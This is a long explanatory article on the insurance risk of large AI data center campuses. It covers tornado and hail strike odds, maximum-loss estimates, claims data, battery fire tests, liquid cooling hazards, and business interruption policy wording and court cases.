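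A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. Imagine a campus one mile wide, and a tornado that travels in a straight line. The tornado hits the campus if any part of its path overlaps any part of the site. The places where it could do this form a strip as long as the track and as wide as the track and the campus combined. Multiplying the area of this strip by the number of tornadoes per square mile gives the approximate chance of a hit:

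Chance per year ≈ tornadoes per square mile per year × track length × (track width + campus width)

This example assumes 0.0005 tornadoes per square mile per year, with tracks 5 miles long and 0.1 mile wide. A real estimate would use local records. The annual chance of a strike is 0.0005 × 5 × 1.1 = 0.00275, or about 0.3%, which is equivalent to one strike in roughly 360 years. The formula ignores the ends of the track, and including them would raise the answer slightly.

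Swiss Re doesn't state the area over which it counted tornado days for its threshold, but it must be far larger than a campus. At the same assumed rate of 0.0005 tornadoes per square mile a year, an area of about 6,000 square miles, larger than Connecticut, would average three tornadoes a year. Even at three times that rate, the area would have to be 2,000 square miles.

For hail, Swiss Re Institute's map does give a unit, the number of days with hailstones over 2.5 centimeters (about an inch) in squares of roughly 25 by 25 kilometers. A hailstorm can also cover much more ground than a tornado. If each storm covered a tenth of the square, a campus in a square with three such days a year would get large hail about once every three years. The hail finding is therefore more informative about an individual campus than the tornado finding, although inch-wide stones may do little harm to a well-built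 roof.

A 0.3% annual chance still matters to insurers. Swiss Re Institute says data center buildings can last up to 40 years, and over that period the chance of at least one strike would be about 10%. An insurer with a share of a hundred such campuses could expect one of them to be struck about every four years. Zurich has already had a strike, at a construction site in 2025.

Most of those strikes would not be disasters. If one tornado in 50 is severe, with a track 30 miles long and half a mile wide, the same formula gives a single campus a 0.045% chance of being hit by one each year, or one hit in about 2,200 years. Across a hundred campuses, that becomes one hit in about 22 years. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate what Aon means by low expected losses with a severe "tail", the small chance of a very large loss.

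### How engineers estimate the largest loss

A probable maximum loss depends on which safeguards the engineer assumes will work. Wells reports that S&P distinguishes this figure, which assumes that safety measures partly fail, from a maximum foreseeable loss, which assumes that they all fail. Two reports on the same building can therefore give very different loss figures even if neither contains a mistake.

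To estimate a fire loss, an engineer usually works through a scenario, choosing where the fire starts, deciding whether the sprinklers control it, and following it until a wall or open space stops it. The estimate includes damaged property and the income lost during repairs. Aon says specialists model data centers by fire compartment, power segment and building cluster. The power segment matters because a fire in one electrical room could shut down halls that didn't burn.

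The $20 billion campus in the earlier example has eight buildings worth $2.5 billion each. If walls divide each building into four equal fire compartments, a fire might cost about $625 million, provided the sprinklers work and the walls hold. If the sprinklers fail and the inner walls give way, the fire could destroy the whole building, a loss of $2.5 billion. Smoke and heat might also damage neighbouring buildings, which is why the owner in that example bought a limit of $3 billion. The loss would go much higher only if the fire crossed open ground to another building.

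Swiss Re warns that a tornado and its debris can easily cross that ground. Suppose the eight buildings stand in two rows of four. A tornado that runs along one row and destroys 60% of each building's value would cost $6 billion. If it crossed the rows and hit one building in each, the same degree of damage would cost $3 billion. A slightly different path would miss all eight. Fire walls wouldn't change any of these losses, so an estimate based on losing one building can be sound for fire but much too low for wind.

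Zurich argues that buildings on many campuses are so far apart that a total loss is unlikely, and that insuring to an estimated maximum loss can be more appropriate than insuring the full value. This is convincing for fire, but spreading out a campus also makes it a wider target for tornadoes. In the earlier formula, spreading it over two miles instead of one raises the chance of a strike from about 0.3% to 0.5% a year. Each tornado would probably hit a smaller share of the buildings, so the owner would have more frequent losses but a smaller worst case. That is usually a good trade when insurers can't cover the worst case.

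Engineers can also estimate storm losses with a catastrophe model, which simulates many thousands of years of storms, calculates the damage in each year, and ranks the results. The maximum loss is the amount that losses exceed, on average, once in a chosen period, such as 250 years. This works well for an insurer with thousands of properties, but it can give a strange answer for one campus. With the assumptions above, a tornado hits the campus about once in 360 years, so its 1-in-250-year tornado loss is zero, while the loss in a scenario where one hits directly along a row is $6 billion. Anyone comparing two maximum-loss figures for tornadoes needs to know which method produced each.

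The amount of damage is uncertain as well. Data centers have wide, low-sloped roofs with many openings for pipes and cables, and Swiss Re notes that the equipment inside is very sensitive to humidity. If a storm tore off part of the roof above a data hall, rain could reach billions of dollars' worth of servers, while the same damage to a warehouse might only wet some stock. Hail and debris could also disable the outdoor cooling equipment and leave the building intact but unusable. A model based on losses at ordinary commercial buildings would probably underestimate these losses.

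Swiss Re Institute considers severe convective storms less well modelled than hazards such as earthquakes. In Aon's *Natural Catastrophe Exposure* (2026), Daniel Raizman of Aon's climate risk practice calls natural catastrophe risks for data centers "largely speculative" because no major loss has set a precedent. Aon sells custom modelling, so it has a reason to find the standard models inadequate. But the criticism is hard to dismiss without a large loss to test the models against.

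### The $10 billion estimate

The most striking published figure for a single site is a natural catastrophe loss of nearly $10 billion. It is often attributed to Swiss Re, but it comes from a remark by Jimmy Keime, the company's head of engineering and nuclear, rather than from its study. Keime spoke to Reuters when the study came out in March, and Asia Insurance Post's *Global insurance premiums from data centres expected to rise to $24.2 billion* (2026) quotes him as saying that one data center location could cause "close to $10 billion" in such losses. A shorter version of the story, Business Recorder's *Demand and risks for global data centre insurance growing*, omits the figure but includes his point that a full loss is very unlikely.

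In September, *2026's calm cat year is luck, not a trend* (Recamara, 2026) gave a similar figure, stating that a large site can have a maximum loss of roughly $10 billion. The article attributes this to reporting from the reinsurance industry's annual meeting in Monte Carlo and names no person or model. The earlier figure covered only natural catastrophes, but the article does not limit this one to them. The figure may be Keime's estimate repeated or a separate one, so it adds little support.

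Keime's figure is at least physically possible. If a campus cost $20 billion to build and was worth $40 billion with its servers, divided equally among eight buildings, a tornado that destroyed half the value of four buildings would cause $10 billion in damage. The average project, at $3 billion, couldn't produce a property loss near that size. The figure therefore makes sense only for the largest campuses, and only once much of the expensive equipment has arrived.

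Keime compared his $10 billion figure with the $107 billion that natural catastrophes cost insurers worldwide in 2025. A loss of that size at one site could add about 9% to a year's total. Insurers would pay the full amount only if the owner, the tenant and anyone else with property there had bought at least $10 billion of cover between them. The Reuters story doesn't specify whether Keime meant the whole loss or the insured part, what type of storm would cause it, or how likely it is. The estimate is best treated as an experienced engineer's judgment of a severe loss at one of the biggest sites. It supports AM Best's view that a single loss could be enormous, but insurers can't use it to set premiums.

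### When losses accumulate

Developers often build campuses near one another to share access to power, land and workers. Swiss Re says Abilene, Texas, and Virginia have large clusters, and warns that a regional catastrophe can affect many sites within a radius of about 20 miles.

Whether one event can damage campuses 20 miles apart depends on the hazard. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,200 square miles. The tornado in the earlier calculation damages half a square mile along a five-mile track, so it couldn't hit two campuses ten miles apart. Aon's scenarios include a tornado that hits many facilities at once, but that would require adjacent campuses, an unusually long track or an outbreak of several tornadoes. Hail, straight-line wind and hurricanes can cover a much wider area. Swiss Re's worst case for a dense market is a hurricane that crosses Texas and brings wind and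 flooding to many campuses at once. An insurer that limits its total exposure within 20 miles therefore protects itself mainly against these broader storms. For tornadoes, its total exposure on one campus and the immediate neighbors matters more.

Accumulation within a campus is harder to see because separate insurance programs can cover the same site, and phased construction adds more programs. S&P describes "stacked" limits, in which each group of buildings gets new cover as construction begins, while operational policies cover those already open. Insured values overlap during construction, so an insurer's exposure may peak before the campus is finished. Vincent Banton of Aon says a new phase can be hard to place with the same insurers because they already have too much exposure at the location.

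One technique for finding more cover increases an insurer's exposure to storms. Aon studies the layout of a campus to see whether its buildings can count as separate insured locations. If they can, an insurer with a maximum of, say, $200 million per location could provide that amount for each of several buildings. This is sensible for fire, but if the insurer did it for four buildings in a row, a single tornado could cost it $800 million unless it had a separate cap on storm losses for the whole campus.

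Reinsurance then brings many insurers' shares back together. Gianfranco Lot, who leads property and casualty underwriting at Swiss Re, estimated that insurers pass on 80% to 85% of these large risks, according to Artemis' *Data centre opportunity for ILS capital must be effective* (2026). Suppose ten insurers each take $300 million of a $3 billion limit and reinsure 80% of it, keeping $60 million each. If the same four reinsurers share the other $2.4 billion equally, each has $600 million at stake, twice each insurer's original share. Reinsurers may not know the addresses they cover, since S&P warns that they have limited visibility into the portfolios that insurers pass on to them.

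This part of the problem has more to do with information than engineering, and companies have begun to work on it. MS Amlin built a database to track its exposure to the same data center across different types of insurance, including nearby power generation. Reinsurance News reports that Aon has a tool that can highlight a single campus with unusually high insured values. Lot said some insurers are also setting up separate reinsurance treaties for data centers, which makes it easier for reinsurers to see where the sites are. These systems depend on every party disclosing what it has insured and where.

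Aon's chief executive, Greg Case, warned in October 2026 that data center clusters could make cover harder to get and complicate developers' access to debt, according to EconoTimes' *Aon CEO Greg Case Says Data Center Clusters Could Limit Debt Access* (2026). An insurer that has reached its own limit for Abilene may have to turn down a well-designed campus there, even if it would insure the same buildings elsewhere.

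## Past claims and new engineering hazards

Unlike modelled losses, claims records cover accidents that have already happened, and two large insurers have released figures from theirs.

### Two claims studies

Allianz Commercial's *The data center construction boom*, published in August 2026, draws on 221 claims worth about €677 million ($782 million), including other insurers' shares of the losses. Fire accounted for 59% of this total and natural catastrophes for 12%, according to Digital Insurance's *80% of new data centers face heightened catastrophe risk*. "Wilful acts", which include crime and cyber crime, came next, followed by power failure. Water damage was the most frequent cause, at 21% of claims, ahead of wilful acts at 19% and fire at 14%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Boom Fuels Rising Fire, Water And Business Interruption Losses* (2026). These percentages imply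 that about 31 fires cost an average of €13 million each, while the other 190 claims averaged about €1.5 million.

FM, a property insurer with its own fire laboratory, studied 15 years of losses at data centers it insures. Swiss Re cites FM's findings that fire made up 10.9% of losses and 42.3% of the cost, and that liquids caused nearly 24% of the cost. Leaking sprinklers account for 9.3% of the cost, and Swiss Re attributes another 10% to liquid that escaped from new cooling systems. That 10% is surprising because operators have only recently begun to pipe liquid to chips on a large scale. Either a few recent leaks were very expensive, or the category includes ordinary plumbing. Paul Heisel, chief underwriter of FM's data center unit, mentions "pipes leaking in general" among the usual losses in FM's podcast *Sound Policy four qualities of a well-protected data center* (2026), so plumbing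 probably explains some of it.

| | Allianz Commercial | FM, cited by Swiss Re |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 221 claims, about €677 million | 15 years of losses at sites FM insures |
| Fire, share of losses by number | 14% | 10.9% |
| Fire, share of cost | 59% | 42.3% |
| Water or other liquids | 21% of claims | Nearly 24% of cost |
| Average fire compared with the average of all other losses | About 9 times | About 6 times |

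The gap between 59% and 42.3% probably has several causes. FM strongly favors sprinklers, which make fires less costly but leaks more common, so fire would account for less of FM's costs and liquids for more. Allianz's sample also seems to span more kinds of insurance, including cover for cyber crime, which a property insurer might not pay for at all. Chance matters too, because the sample includes only about 31 fires. If one of them cost €100 million, leaving it out would cut fire's share of the cost from 59% to 52%.

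Insurers also have to decide what counts as the cause of a loss. Researchers at Texas A&M University were surprised by how much the causes of data center fires overlap, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Chemical engineers fight data center fires* (2026). For example, a battery installed incorrectly can lead to an arc flash, a violent electrical discharge through the air, which ignites other equipment. One insurer might record that loss as human error and another as an electrical failure or a fire.

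The two insurers disagree more seriously about business interruption, the exposure that AM Best thinks may matter most. Allianz Commercial calls it the main driver of severity among the types of insurance it studied. Heisel says most of the cost in FM's record comes from physical damage. The fires in that record usually start in backup power systems or electrical switches, away from the servers. Backup equipment takes over, so the servers keep running and the owner still collects rent.

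Both could be right. Lost income is small if the backups work and can be very large if they don't, so a few long shutdowns could explain much of the difference. The law firm Kennedys agrees with Allianz. Brown and Severs (2026) write in *Data centre fires are increasing risk for insurers* that business interruption and cyber losses typically exceed physical damage. But their reason is that data centers contribute about £4.7 billion a year to the British economy, which isn't evidence about claims.

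The largest individual losses in these sources are far below the modelled ones. Allianz Commercial describes losses of €50 million to €100 million at hyperscale sites from damage to outdoor cooling equipment, a fire started by hot work such as welding, and a delayed opening after power disturbances. Its press release says major fires and natural catastrophes can already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but names no case. The $10 billion natural catastrophe loss that Swiss Re's Jimmy Keime thought possible at one site is nearly 90 times the upper hyperscale figure of €100 million and about 13 times the cost of all 221 claims.

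The average data center fire doesn't seem to have become much more expensive. In PropertyCasualty360's *Data centers are today's high value assets* (2014), an FM research manager put the previous year's average among FM's clients at $17 million. Allianz's average is about $15 million. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most past fires caused losses well within what insurers can cover.

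### Fires and outages since 2021

In September 2025, a battery failed during maintenance at South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs government computer systems. Swiss Re describes an explosion and fire that crippled 647 government services, including tax systems and emergency response. Risk & Insurance calls the cause a suspected battery explosion. About 600 servers shut down, and firefighters had to remove roughly 400 battery packs. A hyperscale campus has far more servers, but losing these was disruptive because they ran important government services.

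A fire at a Digital Realty data center in Singapore in September 2024 also began with a lithium-ion battery. It burned for more than 36 hours and badly disrupted the cloud services of one tenant, Alibaba, according to Swiss Re. Many businesses therefore depended on the building without ever having dealt with Digital Realty.

The 2021 fire at the French cloud company OVHcloud's data center in Strasbourg, which Swiss Re includes among fires that began in batteries, led to lawsuits. Risk & Insurance reports that a court later ordered OVHcloud to pay two customers €250,000 for failing to deliver the backup services it had promised, not for the fire damage itself. That is a small amount for an insurer, but an operator with thousands of customers could face many such claims after one fire.

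The three fires are good evidence that a battery fire can stop important services. But neither Swiss Re nor Risk & Insurance gives an insured loss for any of them, so it is hard to estimate from them what such a fire costs insurers.

In June 2026 another fire broke out in a lithium-ion battery room, at an STT Global Data Centres site in New Delhi. *Mitigating lithium-ion fire risks* (Bizo, 2026), a review for the data center certification company Uptime Institute, reports that the fire did extensive damage, disrupted some online services and may have destroyed data. Attacks on data centers in the Middle East in 2026 also disrupted roughly 100 cloud services, according to Construction Owners' *Proactive Facility Operations Key to Reducing Data Center Loss Risks, Insurer Says* (2026). Allianz's and FM's published categories don't include war, so their figures don't help with such losses.

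An outage can be expensive even without physical damage. In October 2025, an internal technical malfunction disrupted Amazon's US-EAST-1 region, a group of data centers that many online services use. The cyber risk modelling firm CyberCube made a preliminary estimate of $38 million to $581 million in insured losses, according to Banham (2026), in *Enterprise Play*. The estimate was very uncertain, but the top of the range would equal about three-quarters of the cost of Allianz's 221 claims, from a single event. Whether a policy covers an outage like this depends on its wording.

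Most outages cost much less than Amazon's. *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, from the consulting firm BRG, cites a 2025 report in which just over half of respondents put the cost of their latest significant outage above $100,000, and 20% above $1 million. As with fires, the average is a poor guide to the worst case, and an underwriter who looked only at typical costs would miss the possibility of an outage as costly as Amazon's.

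### What the claims records leave out

Most of the data centers in the records were worth far less than the new campuses. FM's *Four Essential qualities of a well-protected data center* (2026) reports experience with more than 1,100 data centers with $250 billion in insurable value, or about $230 million each. The lack of a multibillion-dollar loss in FM's history provides almost no information about the chance of one at a site worth $20 billion.

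Large losses have also had little time to occur. Swiss Re notes that only a few large, next-generation sites are fully operational. At the invented tornado rate used earlier, a 0.3% annual chance of a strike on a one-mile-wide campus, ten such campuses would have about a 95% chance of avoiding any strike over two years. Insurers could go those two years without a tornado claim and learn very little about whether they had charged enough.

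An underwriter also can't calculate the chance of a fire from these percentages. To do that, an insurer would divide the number of fires by the number of data centers it covered and the years it covered them. The published results give each cause's share of losses but not these totals. Bizo reports that major data center fires have gradually become more frequent and considers lithium-ion batteries partly responsible. But the number of data centers has also grown, so the risk at each one may have risen less, or not at all.

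Claims records also omit losses that owners pay for themselves. A hyperscaler with a large retention or a captive insurer may never claim a $20 million equipment loss from an outside insurer. The companies building the largest campuses are the most able to do this, so claims records probably underrepresent their smaller accidents.

Some of these gaps could instead make past losses overstate the risk, since older buildings may have had worse smoke detection or weaker fire barriers than the ones going up now. It matters more whether AI equipment adds hazards that the old sites didn't have.

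### Batteries beside the servers

When a data center loses power, a battery-backed uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carries the load for several minutes while the generators start. Many older systems use lead-acid batteries, but newer ones increasingly use lithium-ion batteries, which store more energy in less space.

The main danger is thermal runaway, in which a lithium-ion cell overheats because of an electrical fault, a manufacturing defect or earlier damage, and a chemical reaction inside it begins to produce more heat and flammable gas. If enough heat reaches the next cell, that cell fails too. Bizo explains that the common nickel-manganese-cobalt type is more prone to this and burns more violently than lithium iron phosphate. Lithium iron phosphate holds less energy, however, so an operator who uses it needs extra cabinets or has to accept a shorter period of backup power.

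The loss from a battery fire depends heavily on where the batteries are. A fire in a separate battery room may destroy the batteries and interrupt the power, but strong walls can keep it from reaching the servers. Batteries inside AI racks have no such walls. FM's guidance, quoted by Swiss Re, describes them as an ignition source "that did not previously exist" in rooms of computing equipment. Daniel Schroeder, a senior risk engineer at Allianz, compared the practice to "letting the fox into the henhouse" and warned that a damaged cell can stay dormant for days or weeks, according to Risk & Insurance.

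Putting out such a fire may also ruin the servers. Many data centers suppress fires with gas because it keeps equipment dry, but Bizo says that gas can delay thermal runaway by only a few minutes. Stopping the spread takes sustained cooling, which in practice means water. The system will probably need to run for at least an hour, and longer if the fire can move between cabinets. In a server hall, that water lands on the most expensive property on the site, rather than mostly on batteries and walls as it would in a battery room.

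Sandia National Laboratories (2026), a US government research center, describes a shift from 48-volt systems to ±400 or 800 volts, in which in-rack batteries can exchange power with the grid as well as provide backup during a blackout. The batteries would then presumably charge and discharge more often. Bizo lists deep, high-power discharge among the conditions that can overheat a cell, so this could raise the risk of failure, although better battery controls might offset it.

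### FM's fire tests

FM has tested how a battery fire spreads. *UPS Battery Safety* (Zeng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports work with the manufacturer Delta Electronics on a battery system intended for Equinix, a large data center operator. Each cabinet held 14 modules (removable battery packs) of 20 nickel-manganese-cobalt cells. An outside laboratory had already put the design through UL 9540A, a widely used test of whether thermal runaway spreads. The laboratory heated a single cell until it failed and didn't ignite the escaping gas. The damage stayed largely within that cell.

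FM's engineers thought a worse failure was realistic, because a battery room contains electrical equipment that can ignite the gas. They heated ten cells in one module and lit the gas with glow plugs. The module's cabinet stood an inch from the cabinets on either side, under ordinary ceiling sprinklers.

| Test | Cabinet design | Cells heated | Gas lit on purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 9540A | Original | 1 | No | Damage largely limited to one cell |
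| FM, first test | Original | 10 | Yes | Fire spread to other modules, and modules in both neighboring cabinets passed 260°C |
| FM, second test | Redesigned | 10 | Yes | Fire stayed in one module, and the neighboring cabinets stayed below 100°C |

In the first FM test, the sprinklers came on after about 24 minutes and had little effect, probably because the steel cabinet kept the water off the modules. Gas burning in the gap behind the cabinet door heated several modules at once. The fire died down, grew again after half an hour, and was releasing 2,400 kilowatts of heat before the team put it out by hand. Part of the mock-up room's ceiling collapsed.

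Delta then redesigned the enclosure without changing the batteries. It gave each module its own compartment, made holes in the door so that gas would burn outside, removed the cabinet's side walls so that water could get in, and added insulation between modules. After these changes, a fire started the same way went out without spreading.

The tests also bear on explosions. Each cell releases about 3.85 cubic feet of gas, so a 20-cell module releases 77. Zeng and colleagues calculate how much free space a room needs to keep well-mixed gas below a quarter of the concentration at which it can ignite, which is 7.35%:

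Room volume = 77 ÷ (0.0735 ÷ 4) ≈ 4,200 cubic feet

If all 14 modules in a cabinet failed together, the same formula would require nearly 59,000 cubic feet. A design that confines the fire to one module therefore also makes the explosion risk much easier to manage.

This is good evidence that a battery cabinet can do well on UL 9540A and still burn badly. The new edition of a leading US battery standard is consistent with this. It now requires large-scale fire tests alongside UL 9540A, which can end before a complete unit is tested, according to Energy-Storage.news' *NFPA 855*. But FM ran only one large test of each design. In the second test, half the modules in the main cabinet were empty, and the neighboring cabinets held no live cells. Zeng and colleagues argue that this didn't matter, because the modules just above the fire were full and survived. That is reasonable, but the room had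 partly open walls, so the tests don't cover a fire in a closed room with little air. The tests also used separate UPS cabinets, so they can't show how a battery fire inside a server rack would behave.

### What FM changed in January 2026

FM publishes engineering guidance for its customers, called data sheets. The sheets are recommendations, but they can affect how much insurance FM will offer, and FM's *Downtime doesn’t compute at AI data centers* (2025) says that authorities often adopt them in building codes. FM fully revised its data center sheet, number 5-32, in January 2026. Swiss Re reports that FM raised its recommended fire rating for walls from one hour to two, tightened its expectations for sprinklers and added a comprehensive section on liquid cooling.

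Heisel gives the example of a single hall with $5 billion of servers that are all exposed to each other, which "may not be insurable". Dividing the hall into $1 billion sections with two-hour walls, which withstand a standard laboratory fire for two hours, makes the risk "much more tolerable". If the walls hold, the probable maximum loss for a fire could fall by as much as 80%.

Two-hour walls are less certain to hold in a lithium-ion fire. FM's cabinet tests, published three months after the new guidance, measured how fire spreads between cabinets, not through walls. They justify FM's concern about batteries but don't show that two hours is long enough. The Singapore fire lasted more than 36 hours, though no single wall was necessarily exposed to flames for that long. In *Lithium-ion batteries and diesel generators in data centres* (2026), Australia's Fire and Rescue NSW prefers four-hour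 construction for battery rooms and considers the performance of walls in lithium-ion fires relatively unknown. According to Bizo, two hours is already standard practice for battery and electrical rooms, so FM's new figure adds no margin there.

FM prefers to keep big batteries away from the servers, and Heisel recommends placing large lithium-ion UPS systems outdoors or in a separate room attached to the outside of the building. This costs little if the designer plans for it, but moving an interior battery room once construction has begun could cost millions and delay the project.

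### Liquid cooling and very dense racks

Coolant that runs directly to the chips is under pressure, so it sprays out when it leaks. FM has already seen losses from failed pipe fittings. The spray can also reach electrical parts and cause arcing, so a small leak could start a fire.

Leaks are expensive mainly because of the equipment they damage. Heisel says some racks now approach $10 million each, so losing one to a leak could cost nearly three times the average claim in Allianz's study, which was about $3.5 million. That would still be a minor loss for a $20 billion campus. Leaks are more likely to produce frequent, relatively small claims than a catastrophe, unless one pipe failure can reach many racks or the liquid starts a fire.

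Swiss Re also worries that the contractors installing the pipes may not have worked on such large cooling networks in data centers before. Glycol, a common additive in the cooling liquid, can burn at high concentrations and temperatures, so FM recommends using as little of it as possible. Leak detectors help only if someone on site knows which valve to close.

Operators also have less time to react to a cooling failure when a rack draws more than 100 kilowatts. If the liquid in one rack's cooling loop weighed 50 kilograms and behaved like water, 100 kilowatts would warm it by about half a degree Celsius every second, or 20 degrees in roughly 40 seconds. Processors can usually slow down or switch off before they are ruined, so a shutdown is more likely than a destroyed rack. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a Microsoft data center in western Europe caused a "thermal event" that disrupted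 customers, according to Banham. An insurer may then face a dispute over lost income even though there is little physical damage.

Clyde & Co notes that high power density increases the fire danger from arcing, short circuits and faulty components. New designs can also add fuel for a fire. According to FM, cables that once ran beneath the floor now often run above the servers in combustible plastic trays, and the partitions between hot and cold aisles may also be plastic.

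### Power plants and hurried construction

A campus with its own gas turbines has the hazards of a power station, including large rotating machines and a supply of flammable fuel. Swiss Re asks underwriters to check whether an experienced outside company runs the plant, because generating power hasn't been a core activity for data center developers. Allianz Commercial is concerned that some developers use refurbished or prototype turbines, which may be less reliable than established models. Large battery installations add risks of fire, explosion and toxic gas.

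Replacing this equipment can take longer than repairing the building. Allianz gives lead times of up to 80 weeks for switchgear and 50 weeks for transformers, and Clyde & Co puts the wait for a gas turbine at eight years. The site in the Parametrix example described earlier had annual rent of $144 million. If a switchgear fire closed it completely for 80 weeks, the owner would lose about $220 million in rent, possibly many times the cost of the switchgear. An owner with spare parts, or able to borrow equipment from another project, would lose far less. These long replacement times are the best engineering argument for AM Best's high rating of business interruption.

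Rushed construction adds to these risks. Clyde & Co lists concrete slab defects, water ingress and storm damage among the common causes of construction losses so far, which is consistent with AM Best's concern about shortcuts in foundations and waterproofing. But the list doesn't show that haste caused these losses, because slabs also crack and roofs also leak on slower projects.

Allianz Commercial considers testing and commissioning especially dangerous. Crews switch systems on for the first time and push them close to their limits, often with temporary equipment and several contractors involved. A small fault missed during installation can then damage something much larger. Commissioning also comes late, when most of the value is already on site. A developer who is behind schedule will be tempted to shorten it.

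FM's Heisel also says shortages have led some builders to replace steel-and-concrete structures with all-steel ones. Heisel doesn't call this a bad risk, but says such buildings may be more exposed to fire and wind. In a webinar, FM advised owners to involve its engineers before a project is 30% complete, because the layout and materials are hard to change later. FM has a commercial interest in being consulted early, but the advice fits the example of the interior battery room.

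### How much good engineering helps

FM makes the strongest case that data centers can be safe to insure, supported by a long loss record. Most fires at its customers' data centers don't reach the servers or interrupt business. Heisel describes the usual losses as "death by a thousand cuts". FM says that during a severe freeze in Texas, many data centers switched to their generators before the grid could fail. A factory without its own power would have had to stop work.

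FM also has an interest in emphasizing this, because it sells data centers both insurance and engineering advice. It can decline to insure owners who ignore the advice, so its record shows what well-protected sites can achieve, and the market as a whole may do worse. Allianz's finding on business interruption gives reason to doubt that backups work as well everywhere.

Data centers commonly follow the N+1 rule, which means having one more generator, pump or other component than the site needs. This is very effective if failures are independent. Suppose a site needs one cooling system and has two, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. The chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If both also depend on the same controller, which fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing all cooling rises to about 11 in 10,000, and adding a third system would hardly reduce it.

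This kind of shared dependence is common enough that FM specifically warns about common controls, shared cable routes and maintenance work. A spare that nobody maintains may also fail to start. FM attributes about 40% of outages to human error. BRG cites a different statistic, that nearly 40% of organizations had a major outage caused by human error within three years. Both figures suggest that extra equipment is not enough to prevent outages. According to Construction Owners, ATA Insurance chief executive Alistair Blundy told a data center conference that facility managers have a central role in reducing losses.

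Peter Hanbury of the consulting firm Bain told Banham that building a campus in separate units can also keep a fire or outage in one building from stopping the whole site. Like Zurich's point about spacing, this argument is convincing for fire damage but weaker for lost income. Hanbury says the units at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, work together as "one giant cluster". If a customer needs all the buildings for a single computing job, a fire that destroys one could make the others less useful until it is rebuilt.

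## Policy wordings and lawsuits

Business interruption policies usually pay for a shutdown only if direct physical loss or damage caused it. ISO, which drafts many standard US policies, includes this condition in its 2012 form *CP 00 30 10 12*, which pays the "actual loss" of income while operations stop. Brokers negotiate special wordings for large campuses, but most keep the same basic conditions.

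### How a business interruption claim works

Suppose a fire destroys the main switchgear at a 300-megawatt campus, and the whole site stays shut for 18 months while the owner waits for replacements.

The owner first has to show that the policy covers the cause of the loss. This is easy for fire, but Morgan Lewis lists faulty construction and design, deterioration, flood and some kinds of water intrusion among the causes that property policies often exclude.

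The second condition is physical damage. Burned switchgear clearly meets it, but courts have had to decide harder cases, and Covington describes three. In *Ingram Micro* (2000), a half-hour power outage at a data center erased programmed settings, and staff spent days restoring them. A federal court in Arizona counted the lost programming as physical damage. In *Ashland Hospital* (2013), the air conditioning in a hospital's data center failed and a storage system overheated. A Kentucky court decided that microscopic heat damage was enough. In *Computer Programming Unlimited* (2022), an Ohio court ruled against a company whose server provider had gone bankrupt, because losing the use of servers isn't physical loss.

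Covington, which represents policyholders, plays down the Ohio ruling, noting that the company moved its clients' data without interruption and claimed only the cost of the move. That distinction is fair, but *Ingram Micro* may help owners less than it used to, because property policies now often exclude loss of electronic data. *Ashland* is more useful for an AI campus, where a cooling failure could physically alter chips. Chen, Viswanathan and Feltman-Frank (2026), in *Data Center Legal Risks*, add that the court went further and treated the loss of the system's advertised 99.999% reliability as physical loss. The hospital's insurer also objected that the replacement had more storage and better software than the original. Owners of AI servers can expect the same objection, since the destroyed model may be out of production by the time they order a new one.

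The policy then covers lost income only after a waiting period, which is 72 hours under the ISO form, according to a summary by the insurance website InsuranceXDate. Most outages end sooner, so the form would pay no lost income for them. "Extra expense", which is money spent to shorten or avoid the shutdown, is covered from the start, so an owner that rents temporary generators on the first day can claim for them.

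After the waiting period, the policy pays the net income the owner would have earned, plus operating expenses that continue during the shutdown, such as payroll. The ISO form also lets a landlord insure only its "rental value". An adjuster (the person who investigates a claim and calculates the payment) therefore has to check whether the lease lets the tenant stop paying rent while the site is shut. If it does, the landlord has lost that rent. Otherwise, the landlord has lost little, and the tenant is paying for a building it can't use.

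Payments continue until the end of the "period of restoration", which is normally the time repairs should take if done at reasonable speed. An owner that repairs slowly, or uses the closure to install a better system, can't claim for the extra months. Long waits for equipment make that time hard to judge. The owner may say replacement switchgear takes 80 weeks, while the insurer argues that a different model would have arrived in 50. In *Bluemile v. Atlas* (2017), which Chen and colleagues describe, a contractor caused a power surge at an Ohio data center, and the data center and its insurer disagreed about how long the covered interruption lasted. An appeals court sided with the data center, relying partly on the rule that courts read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favor. This rule might help a hyperscaler less, since some courts are reluctant to apply it when the buyer's broker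 negotiated the wording.

Income can also stay low after repairs are finished. Bracewell warns in Law360 (2026) that customers who moved their work elsewhere during the outage may not come back, and that a standard restoration period won't cover this. Insurers sell cover for this loss. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA3183 USA Non Marine Property* (2025), a model contract for US property, has a blank for an "extended period of liability", an agreed time after reopening during which the policy keeps paying while income recovers. Landlords probably need this less than cloud companies do now. *State of the Market*, by the real estate services company CBRE, puts vacancy in the main US markets at a record low of 1.4% in the first half of 2026, so a landlord whose tenant left could probably find another.

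### What 18 months of rent comes to

Landlords usually quote data center rent per kilowatt of power each month. At $150 per kilowatt, the 300-megawatt campus earns:

300,000 kilowatts × $150 = $45 million a month

If the policy has a one-month waiting period, an 18-month closure leaves 17 insured months, or $765 million, and the owner bears the first $45 million. Under the ISO form's 72-hour waiting period, the owner would bear only about $4.5 million.

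Current rents are somewhat higher. CBRE's *Colocation Insights* gives asking rates of $160 to $185 per kilowatt in Northern Virginia for tenants that need 10 megawatts or more. CBRE's *Fast Growing North American Data Center Market Set Records in 2025* gives a national average of $194.95, but that figure probably reflects smaller leases, which tend to cost more per kilowatt.

| Monthly rent per kilowatt | Rent from 300 megawatts each month | 17 insured months |
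|---|---|---|
| $150 | $45 million | $765 million |
| $160 | $48 million | $816 million |
| $185 | $55.5 million | $944 million |
| $194.95 | $58.5 million | $994 million |

Andy Hendrix of Westfield Specialty described requests for $1 billion to $2 billion of business income cover at single sites. Those amounts look reasonable for large campuses, given the results above. At $150 per kilowatt, a 300-megawatt campus would have to close for about 23 months to lose $1 billion in insured rent, and for almost four years to lose $2 billion. A one-gigawatt campus would lose $2.55 billion in the original 18-month example. Hendrix also wondered whether the true exposure might be $10 billion. Rent alone can't easily explain that figure, because even the gigawatt campus would have to stay shut for more than five years to lose that much.

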